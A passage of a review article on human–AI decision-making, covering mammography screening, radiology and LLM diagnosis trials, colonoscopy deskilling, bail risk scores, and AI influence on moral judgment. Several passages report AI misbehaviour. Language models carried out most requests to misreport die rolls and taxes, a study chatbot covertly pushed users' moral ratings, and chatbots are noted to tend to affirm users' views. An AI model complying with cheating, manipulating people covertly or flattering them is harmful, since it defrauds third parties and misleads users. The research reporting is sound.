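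Adding participants helps only if they bring something new. Suppose a doctor consults three programs that are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they learned from the same data and make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80 per cent of the time, although three programs agreeing will probably persuade her more than one would. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) weighs this pressure to conform against any gain in accuracy from consulting several AIs. Similarly, if a team of doctors all see a program's answer before they discuss a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had written down a diagnosis first.

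## What happened when AI advice was tried in hospitals and courts?

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged cases whose answers the researchers already knew. In a working hospital or court, the right answer may take years to appear, or never appear, and mistakes harm people. Trials there usually compare professionals who have access to AI with professionals working as usual. Fewer also measure the AI alone, so many can't show whether professionals and AI together did better than either would have alone.

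### Breast screening in Sweden

Some of the strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's public screening programme. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the trial's AI group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

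This arrangement mixes division with advice. The software never cleared a woman by itself, but it determined how many people looked at her mammogram.

The trial's latest results, from January 2026, cover the cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, presents these results alongside the trial's earlier ones.

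| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44 per cent fewer readings. Its sensitivity was significantly higher (p = 0.031). Its rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times that of the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The result met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported reading did not lead to appreciably more interval cancers.

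Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some were presumably caught early, as screening is meant to do, but others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have harmed the woman. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thought a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez was more cautious because none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

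MASAI showed that people using software did better than people without it, but it cannot show whether there was synergy because it did not measure the AI alone. A Norwegian study of a later version gives some idea of what the software might do by itself. That version had an AUC of 0.928, meaning it ranked a random woman with cancer above a random woman without it about 93 per cent of the time. It also gave its top score of 10 to 44.5 per cent of the interval cancers, so it apparently detected something in many mammograms that radiologists had cleared. But a score of 10 is far from a diagnosis. The fall in MASAI's workload implies that about 12 per cent of the women had two readers, and more than nine in ten of those women must have been healthy.

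### Radiologists with chest X-rays

MASAI changed both the number of radiologists who read each image and what they saw, so its results can't separate out the effect of advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested advice separately and also measured how the AI performed alone. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

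Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists, who read every case. A patient counted as having a condition if the average probability the specialists gave was above 50 per cent.

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, they moved their own 18.3 per cent closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average, so there was neither augmentation nor synergy. Access to the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. However, a statistical combination of the AI's estimate and the radiologist's unaided one reached an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's lacked.

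The average hides gains and losses that cancelled out. AI advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues explained this with a model of how a radiologist updates her estimate:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(her own odds)

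Odds are another way of writing a probability. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output would be if the patient had the condition than if the patient did not. A perfect reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1, and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to her own.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25, and the AI's output is 6 times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, her odds should rise to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or 60 per cent. But she has already considered most of the same evidence, so the AI's output should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives 27 per cent. If she ignores this overlap and also gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by the square root of 6, about 2.4,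 and ends at 38 per cent, which is too high even though she underweighted the AI.

According to the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists both underweighted the AI and ignored the overlap between its evidence and their own. Agarwal and colleagues showed that a person who only underweights the AI is never worse off for having it, because she still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can leave her worse off. The ChatBench workers showed little sign of this harm, probably because their evidence overlapped little with the AI's, whereas the radiologists and their AI were looking at the same image.

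Given these mistakes, the researchers calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. This supports deferral over advice, at least until radiologists learn to combine the evidence better.

No patient's care depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than at work. This seems to have mattered little, since a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference and the participants did as well as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. The AI is also several years old, and a more accurate one would shift more cases from the radiologists to the software.

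### Doctors with language models

The way a language model presents a diagnosis seems to affect how accurate doctors are. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in April 2026, reports a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 per cent more accurate than those without a model, 7.2 per cent more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, and 9.7 per cent more accurate than those who saw a comparison of several possible diagnoses.

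This result favors explanations more than most of the earlier experiments did. Step-by-step reasoning may give a radiologist claims that she can check against the image. However, the figures compare groups of radiologists with each other, so they show augmentation but don't establish whether there was synergy.

Everett and colleagues ran a trial in which doctors discussed cases with a version of GPT-4. They also tested the AI alone, and it did about as well as the doctors who used it. Another version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports a higher score for the AI alone, 90 per cent instead of 87, but the difference from the doctors' scores is still not statistically significant.

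A 2025 trial gave 92 doctors five written cases on managing patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The comparison is again with unaided doctors, so it shows only augmentation.

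In the best-known trial, published in 2024, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their ordinary reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, each doctor had an hour for up to six cases, and graders scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

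Sánchez called Goh's trial the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. His review excluded preprints, and he chose the studies without a second reviewer. That description leaves out the trial by Everett and colleagues, which also randomised doctors and found a clear gain. The most likely reason for the different results is that Goh's doctors could use the chatbot as they pleased, or not at all, while Everett's had to compare their own diagnosis with the AI's. But the trials also used different cases and scoring schemes, which may explain part of the difference.

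Written cases probably favour the AI. Somebody has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and written down the useful facts, so the AI has the same evidence as the doctor. In a clinic, the doctor would also notice that the patient was short of breath on the way in, and the AI would not have that information unless she typed it. The chest X-ray experiment suggests that such information is useful. The AI's accuracy when working alone on written cases therefore can't be taken as its accuracy with real patients.

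Telling doctors about the risk may not be enough to protect them. Sánchez also described a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

### When the software is switched off

AI advice can also change how doctors work when they don't have it. The evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Software can analyze the video live and mark possible growths.

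Doctors found more adenomas during colonoscopy when the software was switched on. Sánchez reported a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 per cent. The gain in the first trial was mostly in small adenomas, and neither trial followed patients long enough to count cancers. Neither trial tested the software alone, which would be difficult because a person has to steer the camera.

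In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their hospitals began using it routinely. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of detection were still lower after exposure to AI when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

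Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. Romańczyk suggested that overreliance was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025, in *Fortune*).

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, had described the underlying problem in industrial plants. Designers consider people unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave people the jobs they can't automate. Two of those jobs are watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching because their attention fades within about half an hour when little happens. Taking over requires skills that decline without practice, and operators need them when the plant is behaving abnormally and the work is hardest.

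Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, since their operators get the least practice. She also warned that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned through manual control, which the next generation would not have. She recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that was not possible, practice on a simulator.

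The Polish result fits Bainbridge's argument imperfectly, because an endoscopist using the software does more than monitor it. She still steers the camera and watches the screen throughout, but she may lose the habit of searching the edges of the picture before a marker appears. The study did not follow the doctors to find out whether that habit would return within weeks. By Bainbridge's argument, trainees who have always worked with the software are a greater worry, because they would have no earlier habit to recover.

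The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software. The patients, the workload or the reasons for doing a procedure without AI may have changed at the same time. Sánchez treated the result as a signal from a single study that does not establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

Even if the loss is real, a hospital could still benefit from the software. Suppose the software raises detection by 9 to 14 points when it is on, as in the two trials, and exposure to it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. The hospital would then find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than about 40 per cent of procedures (at a gain of 9 points) or 30 per cent (at 14). The danger is greatest where the software is available only some of the time, or where doctors trained with it move to a clinic that doesn't have it. The calculation combines results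 from different hospitals and assumes that the gain lasts. The gain would shrink if doctors also searched less carefully with the software on.

### What nobody sees after a bail decision

In court, people often can't find out whether a prediction was right. A judge at a bail hearing decides whether to release someone who has been arrested, partly by predicting whether they will come back to court and stay out of trouble. That prediction can be checked only if the judge releases the person. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

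Suppose a judge decides 100 cases without seeing an algorithm's recommendations for them. She releases 70 people and the algorithm recommends releasing 70, but the two groups are not identical.

| Judge | Algorithm | People | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Would release | 60 | 9 |
| Releases | Would hold | 10 | 5 |
| Holds | Would release | 10 | Unknown |
| Holds | Would hold | 20 | Unknown |

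Of the 70 people whom the judge released, 14 (20 per cent) reoffended. Of the 60 whom the algorithm would also have released, 9 (15 per cent) reoffended. The algorithm would have released the ten people in the third row too, and nobody knows whether they would have reoffended, so the lower rate doesn't show that the algorithm is safer.

If u of those ten would have reoffended, the algorithm makes 2u − 10 more mistakes than the judge, counting each released person who reoffends and each person held needlessly as one mistake. The difference could be anything from 10 fewer mistakes to 10 more. The people whom both would hold don't affect the comparison.

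Medicine has the same difficulty, since doctors biopsy only the shadows that worry them. The MASAI researchers waited for missed cancers to appear, and Agarwal and colleagues asked a panel to judge the cases. Neither method works for people in jail, because they have no chance to reoffend outside it and a panel could only guess what they would have done if released.

### A randomised trial of a risk score

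Experiments can avoid part of this problem, and Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one on the Public Safety Assessment. This score uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to predict failure to return to court, new crime and new violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail, a sum deposited to go free, or release on a signed promise. Court commissioners may use the score but need not follow it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. For two and a half years, the court showed them the score in a random half of eligible cases. In their first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues wrote that this was, to their knowledge, the first randomised trial of such a score's effect on judges.

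Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out what the trial can show about accuracy. Call the number of released people who reoffend M, the number held H, and the number who would reoffend if the judge released everyone R. Of the people held, R − M would have reoffended, so H − (R − M) were held needlessly. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

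mistakes = M + H − (R − M) = 2M + H − R

Nobody knows R, the number of people who would reoffend if released. But because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a score, R should be about the same in both halves, so it cancels out when we subtract one half's mistakes from the other's. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the score, the judge holds 300 people and 140 of those released reoffend, while in 1,000 cases with it she holds 280 and 120 reoffend. The score has prevented 2 × 20 + 20 = 60 mistakes, even though nobody can count the mistakes in either half. This method works only if the score affects people solely through the judge's decision. If she told a man that a computer had rated him dangerous, and that changed how he behaved, the comparison would be misleading.

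In 1,891 cases, showing the judge the score made no significant difference to her rate of mistakes on any of the three outcomes. It did change some decisions, as her decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1 per cent of the cases in which she had not seen it and 24.5 per cent of those in which she had. But she imposed cash bail about equally often in both groups, in 25.2 and 25.6 per cent of cases. Following the formula would have meant cash bail in about 36 per cent.

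No court let the score decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate the best and worst it might have done, as in the example with u. Even so, the range was narrow enough to show that the score alone would have imposed cash bail needlessly on more people than the judge did. How much this matters depends on how bad one considers a needless demand for bail compared with a wrong release. For failure to return to court, the data favoured the judge when a needless demand counted at least 1.63 times as much as a wrong release. For violent crime, they favoured her even when it counted only 0.35 times as much. The data did not favour the score at any weight the researchers tried.

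The longer preprint that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) released under the same title also tested a language model, Llama 3, on the same facts. The model too was harsher than the judge and would have demanded needless cash bail more often. A newer model might weigh the facts better, but it would still lack whatever the judge learned at the hearing. The preprint also looked for the best rule for when to show the judge the score, and found it was to do so only when the predicted risks were high. This would have reduced the judge's mistakes by about one in every 100 cases.

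These interim results cover about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial, which ran in one county, and the researchers presented them to illustrate their method. Cash bail does not always lead to jail, because some people pay it and go home.

### Judges who overrule the score

The Dane County judge was no better at overruling the recommendation when she could see it, which suggests that her disagreements were not especially well chosen. Other researchers have studied overrides without a court experiment. One method relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. If a lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would hold, researchers can use the outcomes for those people to learn something about what would have happened if the strict judge had released more people.

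Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used this approach in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), and estimated that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers estimated, rather than observed, how accurate the algorithm would be on its own. In Dane County, by contrast, the judge was more accurate than the score. The two studies had different algorithms, judges and mixes of cases, and a court can't assume that its own judges are among the better 10 per cent.

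Judges may overrule a risk score for reasons other than risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022), Stevenson and Doleac studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores influenced sentences, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. This leniency counts as an error if decisions are measured only by accuracy, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so the judges may have been applying a principle.

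Discretion can also introduce unfairness. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to overrule a lenient recommendation for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Decisions can therefore differ by race even when the score does not take race into account.

### The field and the laboratory

The studies of doctors that also tested the AI alone match the laboratory average that Vaccaro and colleagues reported. On chest X-rays and written diagnoses, the AI alone did at least as well as doctors using it, so there was no synergy. The Dane County result is harder to reconcile with the laboratory results. In the laboratory, combinations tended to show synergy when people were better than the AI, but this judge was better than the score and gained nothing from it. The score may have added little because it was built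 from nine facts, most of which would already be in the case file.

Professionals also seem harder to sway than many volunteers. The score reduced the judge's disagreements with it by about a fifth, from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent of cases, while participants in Holbrook's drone experiments reversed themselves in more than half the rounds in which a robot disagreed. The judge was experienced, responsible for the result and free to ignore the score, whereas the volunteers saw each picture for two thirds of a second. Her behaviour looks more like that of the clinicians who kept their own answers in the failed clinical datasets.

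Field trials usually use an organisation's existing practice as the baseline. MASAI compared the new arrangement with two radiologists, whereas a laboratory study would more often have compared it with one. Field trials can also count the rare, serious errors that average accuracy hides, as one referee of the 2024 meta-analysis wanted. Interval cancers affected fewer than two women in 1,000, so a laboratory study with a few hundred mammograms would probably have contained none unless the researchers had added them deliberately.

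The software may also be less accurate in use than its developers' tests suggest. Sánchez described a sepsis warning system, already used in hospitals, that had an AUC of only 0.63 in an independent test, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors and software do better together than either would alone therefore has to test the software on its own patients.

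## What happens to moral judgment when a machine advises or acts?

A hospital can test how well its software finds tumours, because biopsies and later scans show who had cancer, but it can't test in the same way whether a frail patient with a probable tumour should have had a biopsy. That is a moral judgment, which concerns what ought to be done when the options differ in harm, fairness or rights. Careful doctors who agree on every fact may still disagree about it.

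### Judging a decision that has no agreed answer

Accuracy still applies to the factual part of such a decision. Doctors can learn from records how often a biopsy injures patients of a certain age, but not how to weigh a few comfortable months against a chance of living longer. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) pointed out that philosophers disagree even about whether objective moral truths exist. Anyone judging the quality of moral decisions therefore needs a substitute for accuracy.

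One substitute is agreement with experts. A hospital could put past cases to a five-member ethics panel and count how often a doctor's decisions match the majority. But if the panel splits three to two, a doctor who sides with the majority gets full credit for a decision that two experts think is wrong. Moral expertise is also harder to establish than skill in radiology, where a specialist can point to her record of correct diagnoses. Asking the public instead is disputed because majority preferences may conflict with the rights of minorities. Tolmeijer and colleagues noted this dispute over a survey of how self-driving cars should behave in a crash.

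Moral judgments can be tested for consistency without a panel, because a person should give the same verdict on the same case however it is described. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test for AI models, in which researchers keep a moral conflict the same but change how the story is told or how they ask for the verdict. If the verdict changes with the wording, the model is responding to something other than what happened. However, a doctor who refused a biopsy to every patient over 70 would also be consistent. Someone still has to decide which differences between cases matter, and whether age does is itself a moral question.

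Researchers could instead ask whether a person still endorses her decision after she has had time to think. This avoids imposing anyone else's values on her, but a prejudiced person can remain prejudiced after reflection. The machine's advice may also have changed what she believes on reflection, in which case her later agreement is poor evidence that the advice was good.

A hospital could also examine how the doctor made the decision, checking whether she knew the relevant facts, listened to the patient, had enough time, was free to overrule the software and can explain her reasons. But a sound procedure can produce a cruel decision. The measures can also conflict, since a doctor who departs from the panel's view after a long talk with her patient scores worse on agreement and better on procedure.

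Most experiments on machines and moral judgment measure how much a machine changes people's judgments, but not whether the change is an improvement.

### Aversion to machines that make moral decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018) reported that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. According to *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), earlier research traced this kind of resistance to the belief that an algorithm lacks a human mind.

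Experiments with money have produced similar results. According to *Hiding Behind Machines*, Gogoll and Uhl found that people were strongly averse to delegating tasks to an algorithm when the result affected others. Goldbach and colleagues found that people hesitated to delegate when a decision affected both themselves and a third party. Niszczota and Kaszás found that people preferred human agents especially for financial decisions with moral implications. These experiments support the general idea in other settings, but they are not replications of the original studies.

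People's aversion to AI making moral decisions seems to depend on the dilemma. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. In the experiments in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people judging the trolley dilemma cared mostly about who decided, and they disliked an AI deciding. In the footbridge dilemma, they disapproved of pushing the stranger, and it mattered less whether a person or an AI had chosen to do it. Perhaps people care less about who chose an act when they find the act itself repugnant.

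All these studies concern whether people want a machine to decide. Whether they follow its moral advice is a separate question.

### Trusting an AI's ability but not its morals

Tolmeijer and colleagues measured both attitudes and behaviour. Their 428 participants played drone operators in a simulation. Some had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium, and others had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to choose among three locations. The table shows one example from the gas-mask task and adds the expected number of people saved.

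| Chance of saving the people there | People there | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 34 | 28.2 |
| 51% | 87 | 44.4 |
| 48% | 92 | 44.2 |

People would choose the first location if they wanted to be fairly sure of saving someone, or the second if they wanted to save as many people as possible on average. Both choices are defensible, and the researchers made sure the advice was never clearly bad.

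Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and both gave advice of the same quality. In half of the design the expert only advised, and in the other half the expert's choice stood unless the participant vetoed it. Trust and reliance did not differ significantly between the two halves.

Participants rated the AI as more capable than the human expert (5.66 against 5.15 on a scale up to 7) but less morally trustworthy (4.46 against 5.00). They could also mark a word as not fitting the expert. For each moral word, such as "sincere", an average of about 121 participants did this for the AI and about 45 for the human. The average ratings exclude these answers, so the AI's 4.46 leaves out the people who thought that moral trust in an AI made no sense.

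The paper's abstract states that participants accepted the AI's recommendations more often than the human expert's. This was true only of the last two decisions:

| Decision | Rejected the human expert's choice | Rejected the AI's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 49% | 55% |
| 3 | 46% | 39% |
| 4 | 43% | 38% |

The averages over all four decisions are 47 and 46 per cent, so it is fairer to say that people relied on the two experts about equally. Low moral trust did not stop people from following the AI. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggested that people's confidence in the AI's ability outweighed their moral doubts, partly because neither expert made an obvious mistake.

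Participants also held the AI much less responsible for the harm than the human expert (2.64 against 4.39 out of 7) and assigned some responsibility to its programmer and seller. They felt equally responsible themselves in both cases. Their ratings show whom people blame, which may differ from who should answer for the decision.

### Advice with and without reasons

A chatbot can give reasons for its advice, and these might be what persuades people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this with the footbridge dilemma in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Their 1,269 participants read a question about sacrificing one person to save five, then an answer ChatGPT had written in December 2022, which either favoured or opposed the sacrifice. The researchers removed the argument from half of the answers, leaving only the recommendation, and attributed each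 answer either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". Participants then judged whether it would be right to push a stranger off the bridge to save the five.

| Named source | Argument included | Thought pushing was right, after advice to push | Thought pushing was right, after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
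| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither the argument nor the source had a statistically detectable effect, though with roughly 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of several percentage points. The same team's 2023 study, which used answers with arguments, found much the same, with 63 per cent favouring pushing after ChatGPT advised it and 25 per cent after it advised against it.

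Krügel and colleagues concluded that a dilemma is distressing and that any advice offers an easy way out. On this account, people choose first and find reasons afterwards. Participants who followed ChatGPT gave it less moral authority than the supposed human advisor but rated its advice as more plausible, even though the wording was identical.

Other explanations could be that participants had about five minutes, that their answers had no real consequences, or that they may have taken the advice as a hint about the expected answer. Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how much each kind changed the answers people would have given alone. Most people in other studies oppose pushing the stranger, so the advice to push probably had the larger effect.

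By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote the paper, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer took sides. This protects users less than it seems to, because real moral problems seldom look like textbook ones. A woman who asks a chatbot how to word a message ending her father's home care may not notice that she has asked for moral advice, and the chatbot may not recognise it either.

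### Chatbots that argue for a moral view

Krügel's participants read one short answer, while Lyu and colleagues studied conversations with two versions of GPT-4o. One version followed deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. The other followed utilitarian principles, which hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

To measure the effect, they used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the harm leads to a better result overall, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it leads to a worse result, so both theories reject it. Let I be the share of conflicting dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and C the share of the others. The standard calculation supposes that she decides by outcomes with probability U, and that when she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability D. Then

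C = U + (1 − U) × D and I = (1 − U) × D, so

U = C − I and D = I / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten agreeing dilemmas and six of the ten conflicting ones has U = 0.3 and D = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If she later rejects it in nine agreeing dilemmas and three conflicting ones, U rises to 0.6 and D falls to 0.75. These scores measure a person's moral inclinations, not the quality of her judgment.

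In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with one of the chatbots, exchanging about 49 messages in all, and judged again. Two weeks after that they judged once more without help. The two groups started out almost identical, but after the conversations they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning, each in the direction of their chatbot. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

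Lyu and colleagues took this as evidence that people had absorbed the arguments. But participants faced the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may simply have remembered their earlier decisions.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, is a partial answer because it also covered topics that the chatbots had not discussed. After the conversations, participants rated their support for 11 new policies. The deontological chatbot's influence on people's moral leanings was associated with lower support for policies as different as abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination, firearm restrictions and harsher interrogation of terrorists. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues suggested that people who worry about doing wrong see a new policy as an act they would be responsible for, and prefer to leave things alone.

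These indirect estimates combine the chatbot's effect on people's leanings, which the experiment randomised, with the link between leanings and policy views, which it did not. They don't by themselves show that people who talked to the deontological chatbot opposed the policies more than people who talked to no chatbot.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also followed people for about two weeks. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above five and for strictness if it was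 below.

The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for leniency. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 6.8. Teng and colleagues described the effect as growing over time, but the further changes after the conversation were not statistically significant. The strictness result also comes from only 26 people. Effects on how severely participants wanted to punish the acts were small and inconsistent.

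The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate something twice. Ratings of the control acts did not change, but they averaged 5.4, already near the middle, so little drift would be expected. Teng and colleagues reported that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. They also inferred that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since a person can notice an argument and still like whoever makes it.

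Researchers deliberately set up both persuasive systems. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* cites evidence that ordinary chatbots, by contrast, tend to affirm the user's own perspective. Someone who asks one about a quarrel with her sister may therefore be more likely to hear her own view repeated than to hear an unfamiliar moral theory.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

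People can also leave a morally doubtful act to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this in 13 experiments. In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

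In the first experiment, with 597 people, some participants reported the rolls themselves and others gave a machine instructions in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

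Köbis and colleagues attributed the pattern to people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" cannot avoid knowing that she is lying, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The percentages were almost the same in a second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

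The figure of 15 per cent is less striking given that the dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest. People choosing at random would have been scored as honest about 14 per cent of the time. Some may have chosen a middle setting because they didn't know what it did. The main findings held when the researchers used the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the scoring doesn't fully explain them.

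When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating. Participants asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a person. In a second task, participants reported earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted a slightly smaller share of income declared with a machine (82.9 per cent) than with a person (85.0 per cent).

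The larger difference was that language models complied with requests to cheat more often than people did. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. A clerk might refuse a hospital manager's request to bill for tests that nobody had done, but the manager could instead tell an AI agent to maximise revenue and not look at how it did so.

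Warnings reduced the models' compliance. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting and came at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness worked less well, although they would be easier to apply everywhere. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and later models may refuse more often.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members together contribute enough. A selfish player in that game can lose money too, whereas someone who lies about a die roll loses nothing. The paper also mentions an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people chose the human agents who would donate the least, so some of the temptation to behave selfishly comes from having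 any agent, human or machine.

### Sharing moral decisions with a firefighting robot

A designer can also have the machine pass the hardest moral choices to a person. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this with 72 participants, who each worked with two robots that searched a simulated burning building for victims. The robots estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, made the less sensitive ones themselves and left the others to the participant, who could always take over a decision or hand one to the robots.

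The estimates came from a survey of 54 people, which the researchers designed with the Rotterdam fire brigade. For the decision whether to send in a firefighter to rescue a victim, the formula was

M = 6.47 − 0.050 × R − 1.91 × T − 0.48 × D

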